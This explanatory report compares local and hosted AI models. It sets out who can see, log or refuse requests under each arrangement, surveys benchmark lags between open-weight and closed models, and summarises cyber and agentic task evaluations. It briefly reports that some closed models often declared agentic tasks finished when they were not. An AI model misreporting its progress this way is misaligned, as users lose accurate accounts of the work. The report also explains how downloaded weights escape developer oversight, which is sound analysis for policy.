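# Why users leave local AI models for hosted ones, and what that means for oversight

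## Local and hosted models: who can see or stop a request

People can run an AI language model on their own computer or send their requests to a company that runs one on its servers. Hosted models are usually more capable, which gives people who run their own a reason to switch. A company that hosts a model can read what its users send, refuse a request, replace the model or close an account. Nobody else can do these things when a person runs a model on a laptop with the network switched off. Many of the measures that AI developers take against harmful use depend on this access and control, but users may have good reasons not to want a company to read their requests.

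### What a model is and how a request reaches it

A language model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them. During training, a developer adjusts these numbers using large amounts of text until the model produces useful output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the numbers parameters. Weights are the parameters that set the strength of the connections inside the model, though in everyday use the two words mean much the same. The weights are stored as an ordinary file, which anyone who has it can copy.

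Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word, and most hosts measure use and charge for it by the token. A 20-page contract might come to 12,000 tokens. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the November 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-5 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading the contract and writing a one-page summary would cost about two cents.

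Running a model takes software as well as weights. On personal machines, a widely used program is llama.cpp, which is free and which Lee, Li and Widder (2026) study in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*. It loads the weights, manages memory and does the arithmetic that produces each token. It can also use weights stored at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number, so that a model with 7 billion parameters fits in a home computer's ordinary memory. Desktop applications such as Ollama and LM Studio build on it.

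A hosted model runs on similar software in a data center. Users reach it through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. A document program, for example, would call an API each time someone pressed its "summarize" button. Requests may also pass through a router, software that decides which model, local or hosted, handles each one. Some users write their own routing rules, while others use a company such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts through one interface.

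### Whose weights, and whose hardware

People discussing "local" or "open" AI tend to conflate two questions: whether the public can download a model's weights, and whose hardware the model runs on.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on any hardware. Examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers don't release the training data and code. Only the developer and the cloud companies it licenses hold the parameters of a closed model, such as GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, so users can reach the model only through a service. Separately, the terms "local" and "hosted" describe whose hardware runs the model. Local use means running a model on hardware the user owns or fully controls, and hosted use means sending requests to a model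 on another party's servers.

A model with public weights may still run on someone else's hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the release of a model from access to it, meaning the money, equipment and skill people need to use what a developer has released. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, one of their examples, but running it takes at least eight data-center processors, even at reduced precision. Those processors cost about $200,000 in early 2025, not including servers. People without that equipment can still use the model by sending requests to someone who has it.

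The same user can also combine local and hosted models. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One*, an essay from August 2026, describes its author's home machine, which has two consumer graphics cards and runs around the clock. The machine runs Qwen3.8-27B locally and calls GLM 5.2 on a cloud service for complex tasks. Both models are open-weight, but part of the work still happens on a company's servers.

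Closed models are always hosted, because a user who could run one at home would have the model file and could pass it on.

### What oversight means

Oversight here means the ability to see how a model is used, intervene in that use and correct the model afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists what a developer can do while it hosts its own model. The developer can monitor use, detect unusual activity and investigate abuse. It can limit how many requests a customer sends, or revoke access. It can also withdraw the model or update its safeguards, which are measures that make harmful use harder, whether trained into the model or applied around it.

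The developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy. The holder of the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass on the result without telling anyone. The loss is clearest when a model needs fixing. Bengio and colleagues point out that a host can roll out a fix to all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make people install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers some partial substitutes, including hidden marks that help trace a modified model to its source and the study of abuse on comparable hosted systems. These give the developer clues about misuse in general but do not show what a particular person is doing.

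A company that downloads open weights and serves the model to customers can oversee its use, even though the developer no longer can. The company receives customers' requests and can refuse them, but a customer it refuses can take the same request to another company with the same weights. Moving from local to hosted use therefore changes who can oversee a request, while the number of parties that can serve it depends on whether the weights are open or closed.

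### One contract, four arrangements

Suppose a lawyer at a small firm wants a one-page summary of a confidential supply contract. The firm could run an open-weight model on the lawyer's laptop or on a server that it rents and controls. It could send the contract to a third-party host, a company that serves open-weight models made by others. Or it could use a closed model, hosted by the developer or a partner cloud. In each case, different parties have the practical ability to see or stop the request, whatever restraint their policies promise.

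| Arrangement | Holds the text | Could log it | Could refuse it | Could change the model | Could face an order for records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, own device | Firm | Firm | No outside party | Firm | Firm |
| Open-weight, rented server | Firm, on the cloud company's machine | Firm | Cloud company, only by cutting off the server | Firm | Firm; cloud company |
| Open-weight, third-party host | Firm; host | Host; any router | Host; any router | Host | Firm; host; any router |
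| Closed, developer or partner cloud | Firm; whoever runs the servers | Whoever runs the servers; developer if the terms allow | Developer or cloud | Developer | Firm; whoever holds records |

The laptop loads the contract into memory and produces the summary there. If the lawyer uses Ollama, the company behind it does not see the text, though Ollama's *Privacy Policy* allows it to collect limited metadata, such as the app version and the number of requests. The model may refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but the firm can modify the model or choose another. A court could still order the firm to produce the contract and any saved summary, but there is no host to receive a separate order.

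Ollama also offers cloud models in the same application, and choosing one sends the contract to a server. Ollama says it does not store such content, and a setting turns the cloud features off. Other parties also influence the software that runs the model. Ollama automatically downloads its own updates on Windows and macOS, and the founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face, the main distributor of open-weight models, in February 2026. Lee and colleagues argue that control over local AI has shifted towards hardware makers, distributors and a core group of maintainers. These groups influence which models run well and in what file format, but that influence does not by itself let them see the contract.

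The rented server is harder to classify. *Thomson* (2026) describes an organization that runs models such as GLM-5.2 with its own software on reserved servers, and whose system has handled more than 40 million requests since April 2026. When the law firm rents a server this way, the contract leaves the building and sits in the memory of a cloud company's machine. The firm's own software receives it and controls what is logged, and the cloud company plays no part in answering the request. The cloud company can switch off the server, but it has no ordinary way to refuse one summary and allow the next. It knows who pays for the machine and when it runs. An order to the cloud company could reach those records, and perhaps the disk if the firm had left it unencrypted.

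Terms vary for models that a firm runs on rented servers. Solaiman and colleagues use "local hosting" only for independent local hardware, and "self-hosting" for both that and rented cloud machines. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) defines "local" broadly to include a company's whole infrastructure as well as its end devices. A rented server under the firm's control is close to a laptop in terms of who can read individual requests, but closer to a hosted service in terms of the risk of being cut off.

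When the firm uses a third-party host, the host's software receives the contract to answer the request. The host could log, screen or refuse the request, and could replace the model with a newer or compressed version. The developer of the weights need not be involved. What the host keeps depends on its policy and the customer's settings. At Together AI, which serves open-weight models, prompt storage is off by default for new customer organizations, but the company keeps the token count, model name and time of each request. Under those settings, an order for stored records should show that the firm sent about 12,000 tokens to a particular model on a particular morning, but should not produce the contract. If the firm turns storage on, Together AI keeps the text and may use it to improve its products.

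A commercial router adds another company between the customer and the model's host. OpenRouter stores prompts only if the customer opts in, with exceptions for suspected child sexual abuse material and for certain hosts where it or the host may keep requests to prevent abuse. It offers a 1% discount to customers who let it use their text. Each host also has its own retention policy, so the firm has to check both the router's terms and the host's. Technical design can limit what a host sees. DuckDuckGo, which offers several companies' models in its chat service, labels two hosted open-weight models "zero provider visibility".

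When a developer hosts its own closed model, one company controls the text, the safeguards and the weights. OpenAI logs API use by default for misuse monitoring, which means automated and human checks for harmful use. The logs may contain prompts and replies, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to prevent harm. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content left out of the logs. Retention also depends on how the text is sent. If the lawyer uploads a contract to OpenAI's file store, it stays there until somebody deletes it.

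*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits how much control such a customer has at each layer. The customer has partial control over data, infrastructure and the record of its own requests, but none over the model, which the vendor may update. If the vendor is abroad, foreign law also affects who can demand the records.

When a partner cloud sells access to a model, the company that holds the user's text can change while the model stays the same. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to accept a mode that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' retention with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For earlier models on Bedrock, that data had stayed inside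 AWS. AWS has since changed the terms, and customers who had accepted the June version did not have to do anything. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it, and Anthropic receives nothing. AWS retains no text for Claude Opus 4.8, an older closed model on Bedrock.

Anthropic can set such conditions because nobody may serve its models without its permission. When AWS announced the next version, it noted that Anthropic's extra rules on retention, safety review and access apply wherever a company offers the model. Rules for open-weight models on the same servers can be looser. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it, but exempts gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. AWS gives no reason, but a plausible one is that OpenAI has little bargaining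 power once anyone can host the weights. AWS can still suspend a customer's access to any model on Bedrock, including gpt-oss.

Many organizations will use more than one of these arrangements. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), which concerns Dutch institutions, lists requirements for a mixed set-up, including a classification of uses, routing rules and clear boundaries of responsibility. The law firm would need the same. If its router chooses a model based only on document length, because the laptop handles long documents badly, it will send the long contract to a host even though the contract is confidential.

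## Benchmark comparisons of local, open-weight and closed models

How much the law firm loses by keeping its contract on a laptop depends partly on how much less capable the laptop's model is. Researchers usually estimate this gap with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as science questions with known answers or programming problems that software can check. Most published comparisons are between the best open-weight model of any size and the best closed model. The best open-weight models are far too large for a laptop, so these comparisons are mostly about models the firm could use through a third-party host.

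### How a lag in months is computed

A difference in benchmark scores means little to anyone who doesn't work with the benchmark, so many researchers convert it into time. They take an open-weight model's score, find the date when a closed model first reached that score, and count the days in between.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models using the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on November 4, 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

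The leading American open-weight model on the same date was Amazon's Ergo. It scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Some older models were closer to the best closed models of their day when they were released. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

A lag computed this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it can fall by months at once. The figure for a single date therefore depends heavily on how recently such a model came out. The measure is also backward-looking, so K3.1 Pro's three-month lag does not mean that an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2 in three months. Nobody can measure that interval until one does. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

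### Results on general tests

Averaging the gap over many days gives a steadier estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap was about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the analysis for January 1 to May 28 of that year and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

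The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI randomly redrew its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

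The stricter figure fits better with the 8-point gap. Epoch AI found that after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the leading ECI score rose by about 14 points per year. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. Even six months may understate the gap, because the index includes only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

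The gap appears to have narrowed over the summer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 ECI points on September 1. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* judged that the model would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek-R1.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, also used data from the evaluation group METR to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes about half the time, based on how long they take a human. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the closed model manages 12 hours of work, the open-weight model manages about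 seven.

A lag in months can stay short while the difference in ability grows, because the frontier does not advance at a steady rate. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported an ECI score of 166 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By mid-November its successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The two models came out less than three months apart, and the eight-point difference between them is as large as the whole gap that Epoch AI measured in May. An open-weight model could trail by three months both before and after such a jump and still be much further behind in ability afterward.

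Different indexes can also rank the same models differently. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Artificial Analysis had scored it 55 on its Intelligence Index, a separate measure from the one Raschka used. Only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) scored higher, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 were level.

### Why private tests show a wider gap

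Anyone can download a public benchmark, so its questions may end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. A developer can also test many versions of a model on it and keep the changes that raise the score, which tends to improve the score more than the underlying ability. Both are harder with a private benchmark, because its owners don't publish the questions.

In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The method, which differs slightly from Raschka's, measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossing each score threshold on a benchmark. The thresholds are usually 5 percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, which matches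 the 130 days Raschka gives for R1.

The most likely reason the gap is wider on private benchmarks is that developers of open-weight models tune harder on public ones. Epoch AI also considers this plausible and lists it among the reasons its four-month figure may be too low. But part of the difference could come from how people run private tests. Testers often send private questions to third-party hosts that promise not to keep them, and some hosts serve open-weight models with small faults that lower their scores. Developers of closed models have also had access to some supposedly private questions. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could have made closed models look better sooner than they should have. The private and public benchmarks also differ in subject matter. All three reasoning benchmarks in the set are private, so it is hard to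 separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of topic.

The private figure is probably the better guide for someone choosing a model. No developer has tuned a model on the law firm's contracts, so the firm's work is like a private test in that respect. Epoch AI's own specialized tests also tend to show longer lags than its general index. In September 2026, it reported results on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, gives the lag on that test as about seven months.

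It is less clear whether the gap is growing. On both public and private benchmarks in the set of 17, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has widened since. Epoch AI's average gap also rose, from three months to four, but the change is small and the two averages cover periods of very different length. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued in August 2026 that any fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading history, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. The tests used to compare frontier models in 2023 included simple multiple-choice questions. Once nearly all models answer these correctly, their scores converge even if the models differ greatly on harder work.

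### A closer look at cybersecurity

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, is one of the more detailed comparisons. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. It compared them with closed models in two ways.

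The researchers first gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. They sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 for someone technical but new to cybersecurity, 25 for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

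The other test was an agentic task, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. AISI simulated a corporate network of about 20 machines and set an attack of 32 sequential steps that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest closed models for cybersecurity even at the time.

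AISI combined the results of the two tests and put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in this field had narrowed.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on only the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI reached the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. All of these prices are for hosted use, so they do not show the cost of running either open-weight model on one's own hardware.

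AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalls partway through, the cause could be a lack of cybersecurity skill or an inability to follow a long plan, and the results do not distinguish between the two. The simulated networks also had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. These tests do not show how the models compare on other subjects.

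GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were no longer the strongest, because the best closed models had improved sharply in the few months by which it lagged. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2's release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

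AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, repeated at least part of it. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model had strong capabilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai but has little commercial reason to exaggerate how quickly a rival has caught up. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Defenders can use an interval like this to prepare if they have access to the closed models.

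### The device gap

These lags are for the best open-weight models, whatever hardware they run on. The best ones do not fit on ordinary personal hardware, so people who run models at home lose further capability. The device gap is the part of the capability gap that results from this limit.

Size matters because a computer needs to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory they take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 35 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 35 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 17.5 GB. One of the most powerful gaming graphics cards, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and cost just under $2,500 in 2025.

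| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB cards to hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | 1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 550 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 44 |

The Kimi K3 figure comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis written a day after Moonshot announced the model. At the 2025 price, 44 cards would cost about $110,000, not including the machines to hold them.

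Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Raschka lists Ergo as having 55 billion active parameters out of 1.1 trillion. Using fewer parameters makes the model faster, since the computer does less arithmetic for each token, but it hardly reduces the memory needed. The next token may use different parameters, so all of them have to be readily available.

Besides its weights, a model keeps in memory a working record of the text it has processed, which grows with the length of the text. In an August 2025 study of consumer hardware, Epoch AI calculated what would fit on a 24 GB card, which holds about 22.4 GB in binary units. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits took 13.6 GB, the record for about 8,000 tokens took 6.6 GB, and other overhead took 2 GB. The total was 22.2 GB, so the limit was about 27 billion parameters. For a 32 GB card, it was about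 40 billion.

The law firm's contract is longer than this calculation assumes. At the same rate, 12,000 tokens would need about 9.9 GB of working memory, and the 27-billion-parameter model would no longer fit on the smaller card. The firm could choose a smaller model or one designed to use less working memory. It could also move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, which slows the model down, or store the weights at even lower precision, which makes the answers worse.

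Epoch AI used these limits to estimate how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match frontier performance. It drew one trend line through the scores of the best open-weight models that would fit on the card and another through those of the best models of any kind, then measured the average time lag between them. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which includes both of those tests. The longest lag was 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

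That last result suggests that the shorter lags may make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. However, the small models' LM Arena ratings were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier models.

The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a fairer estimate of the device gap because they put all the models on one scale. Subtracting Epoch AI's three-month lag for open-weight models of any size from the figures above would mix two studies that used different tests and methods. In late February 2026, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, and the best open-weight model in the data, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is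 small enough for a 32 GB card, scored 144.9. The small model was nearly 12 points behind Gemini, and about 3 of those points were due to the device gap between it and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's o3 had passed the small model's score ten months earlier.

This estimate is rough. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash overlap a good deal, so the true difference could be close to zero or much larger than 3 points. The Qwen score also comes from a version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to 4 bits on a home computer may do worse. Still, a ten-month lag falls within the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found the previous August.

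Epoch AI has since published several new measurements for open-weight models of any size, but its list of that work shows no update for consumer hardware. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about running models on one's own hardware, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would be able to run a model matching GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That would be around the end of 2027 at the earliest, about a year and a half after GLM-5.2's release. Because GLM-5.2 was behind the closed frontier, at least in cybersecurity, the forecast implies that home users would wait longer for frontier-level performance than Epoch AI measured in 2025.

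## Controlled tests of which tasks local models can do

The law firm needs a laptop model that can summarize a contract, not one that matches the best closed model at everything. A lag of several months might not matter for that job, but it might rule out using a local model for another, such as having an agent search ten years of the firm's files. Researchers have run local and closed models on the same tasks to find out where the lag affects results.

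### Single questions

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and Together AI, covers the simplest kind of use, in which a person asks one question and gets one answer. The researchers ran more than 20 local models on about a million queries, using eight kinds of processor. About half of the queries were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat collection. Most of the rest were reasoning questions from the NaturalReasoning dataset. Another 38,500 came from two exams, MMLU-Pro and the harder SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects.

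The researchers counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token. This includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters in total and needs roughly 60 GB for its weights at 4 bits. Local hardware in this study therefore includes Macs with 128 GB of memory as well as gaming cards.

The title refers to a model's accuracy divided by the power its processor draws, which rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Coverage, the share of queries that a model answers successfully, is more useful for deciding where to send a request. The best single local model covered 23.2% of queries in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Part of the rise came from larger machines, since the 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, fits on an ordinary laptop and the 2025 model, gpt-oss-120b, does not.

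The researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the best closed models in October 2025. The table gives the share of queries each model answered successfully.

| Queries | Best closed model | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chat) | 89.5% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam) | 87.4% | 78.3% | 73.4% |
| NaturalReasoning | 82.9% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
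| SuperGPQA (graduate exam) | 66.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% |

gpt-oss-120b matched the best closed model on chat but was 9 to 18 points behind on the other three test sets. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a gaming graphics card, trailed by at least 12 points on all four, including ordinary chat.

Coverage was lower in technical fields. At least one local model succeeded on more than 93% of queries in creative fields, but on only about 60% in architecture and engineering. Difficulty also made a large difference within a field. On legal queries, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 87.1% of the chat prompts, 61.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 43.6% of the SuperGPQA questions. Summarizing a contract is probably closer to the chat prompts, while working out how two clauses interact under foreign law is probably closer to the exam questions. Closed models also fail hard questions, and the best of them missed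 a third of SuperGPQA, so low coverage is not always a reason to switch.

The chat result is the weakest evidence of the four. Chat prompts have no answer key, so a language model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. A reply counted as a success if it was at least as good as Qwen's, and a much better reply earned no extra credit. GPT-5 scored 81.9% on this test, below gpt-oss-120b, although it beat gpt-oss-120b on the other three sets. The test can show that a local model's replies are about as good as those of a large open-weight model, but it provides little evidence of how much better a closed model's replies might be.

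The headline figure from Saad-Falcon and colleagues is that local models can handle 88.7% of queries. This assumes that each query goes to a local model that answers it successfully, which nobody can know in advance. The method also gives local models more than 20 chances at each question and closed models only three, and local models come out ahead on three of the four question sets. The researchers acknowledge this effect. They also give two different figures, 88.3% and 63.0%, for the share of NaturalReasoning questions that at least one local model solved. With the lower figure, the average across the four sets would be about 83%.

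The queries are also easier than some real work. The researchers dropped chat prompts that were not in English or were longer than 32,000 characters. The law firm's contract would have been too long, since its 12,000 tokens, at about four characters each, come to about 48,000 characters.

Results from a working system suggest that local models can come close to hosted ones on questions about an organization's own documents. *Archi* (2026) describes an assistant for staff at CMS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. The best version using a self-hosted Qwen model scored slightly below GPT-5.5 and matched GPT-5.3, which OpenAI had released about four months before the paper was written. CMS ran the model on data-center processors, so a laptop might not do as well.

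### Agentic tasks

*Intelligence per Watt* includes a small test of agentic tasks, but the test does not compare open models with closed ones. The researchers ran the same open-weight models on a 128 GB Apple desktop and on a server with eight data-center processors. MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, completed 37.5% of 80 command-line tasks on the desktop and 39.7% on the server. The researchers compressed the models to fit them on the desktop, so the 2-point difference may reflect compression as well as hardware, and with so few tasks it could be chance. The desktop was clearly slower, taking about 11 times as long.

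In *Using Local Coding Agents* (2026), Raschka tested several models on his own machines with five small programming tasks. He ran them inside three coding harnesses, the software that lets a model read files, make edits and run commands. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, solved four of the tasks in Qwen-Code, its developer's own harness, and all five in Anthropic's Claude Code. North Mini Code, a model of similar size from the Canadian company Cohere, had the same results in both. The tasks were not trivial, since the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B failed most of them in Qwen-Code.

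Both larger models needed up to 30 GB of memory with long inputs. They produced about 40 tokens per second on a Mac Mini, roughly as fast as Raschka gets answers from GPT-5.5. The harness also affected running time, because Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's Codex. In one Claude Code run, the model read about 578,000 tokens over 25 turns and wrote only 4,500.

Five tasks are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that solves 55% of such tasks would pass all five about one time in 20. Raschka also warns that his tests check whether code works, not whether it is readable or well designed. He considers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 better than the local models and still uses hosted tools for most of his coding.

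*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared 16 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters with GPT-5, a closed model, on 30 artificial tasks at six levels of difficulty. The best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, passed 60.0% of its runs, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5. Gemma was better at following instructions without tools, and the two were about equal when a task needed a single tool call.

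On the hardest level, a model had to plan across 8 to 12 tool calls while keeping to fixed constraints. GPT-5 passed 10% of those runs and Gemma passed none. Each level had only five tasks, so the results for the three levels in between were too uncertain to show which model was better. GPT-5 was nine months old by then, and OpenAI had released stronger models.

The gap was much wider when tasks resembled a personal assistant's work. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) simulates the computer of a fictional user, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*, with 17 web applications, 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. In one of the 184 tasks, the agent must work out whether he can afford two trips he has booked, given his credit-card balance. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement, but the researchers also gave partial credit.

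| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial credit | Completed when a task spans 7 or more applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0% |

Both Qwen models fit on a 32 GB graphics card when quantized to 4 bits. The larger one earned nearly as much partial credit as GPT-5.4 mini but completed fewer than half as many tasks. For a user who wants a finished job, the difference between Qwen and Opus is far greater than the chat results suggest.

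The models themselves account for only part of this gap. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini often declared a task finished too early, which helps explain why they did so much worse than Opus. The smaller Qwen model earned 20.2% partial credit when it could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, but 7.0% when it also had a command line. Jang and colleagues ran each model once per task, so small differences in the table mean little.

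*OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), from the same Stanford group as *Intelligence per Watt*, measured how much a local model's accuracy depends on the software around it. The researchers ran OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, first on Claude Opus 4.6 and then on Qwen3.5-9B, changing nothing else. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on PinchBench, a set of everyday assistant tasks, and from 58.0% to 19.2% on GAIA, which requires more research and reasoning. They then rewrote the instructions, tool descriptions and settings to suit the small model, which raised its accuracy to 88.4% on PinchBench but only 41.5% on GAIA.

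Much of the initial drop on PinchBench therefore came from running a small model in software designed for a large one. Someone who tries a local model this way may think it is worse than it is. Even so, the retuned model was almost 17 points behind on GAIA. The comparison also slightly favors the local model, because the researchers adjusted the software for Qwen and left Opus with the default version.

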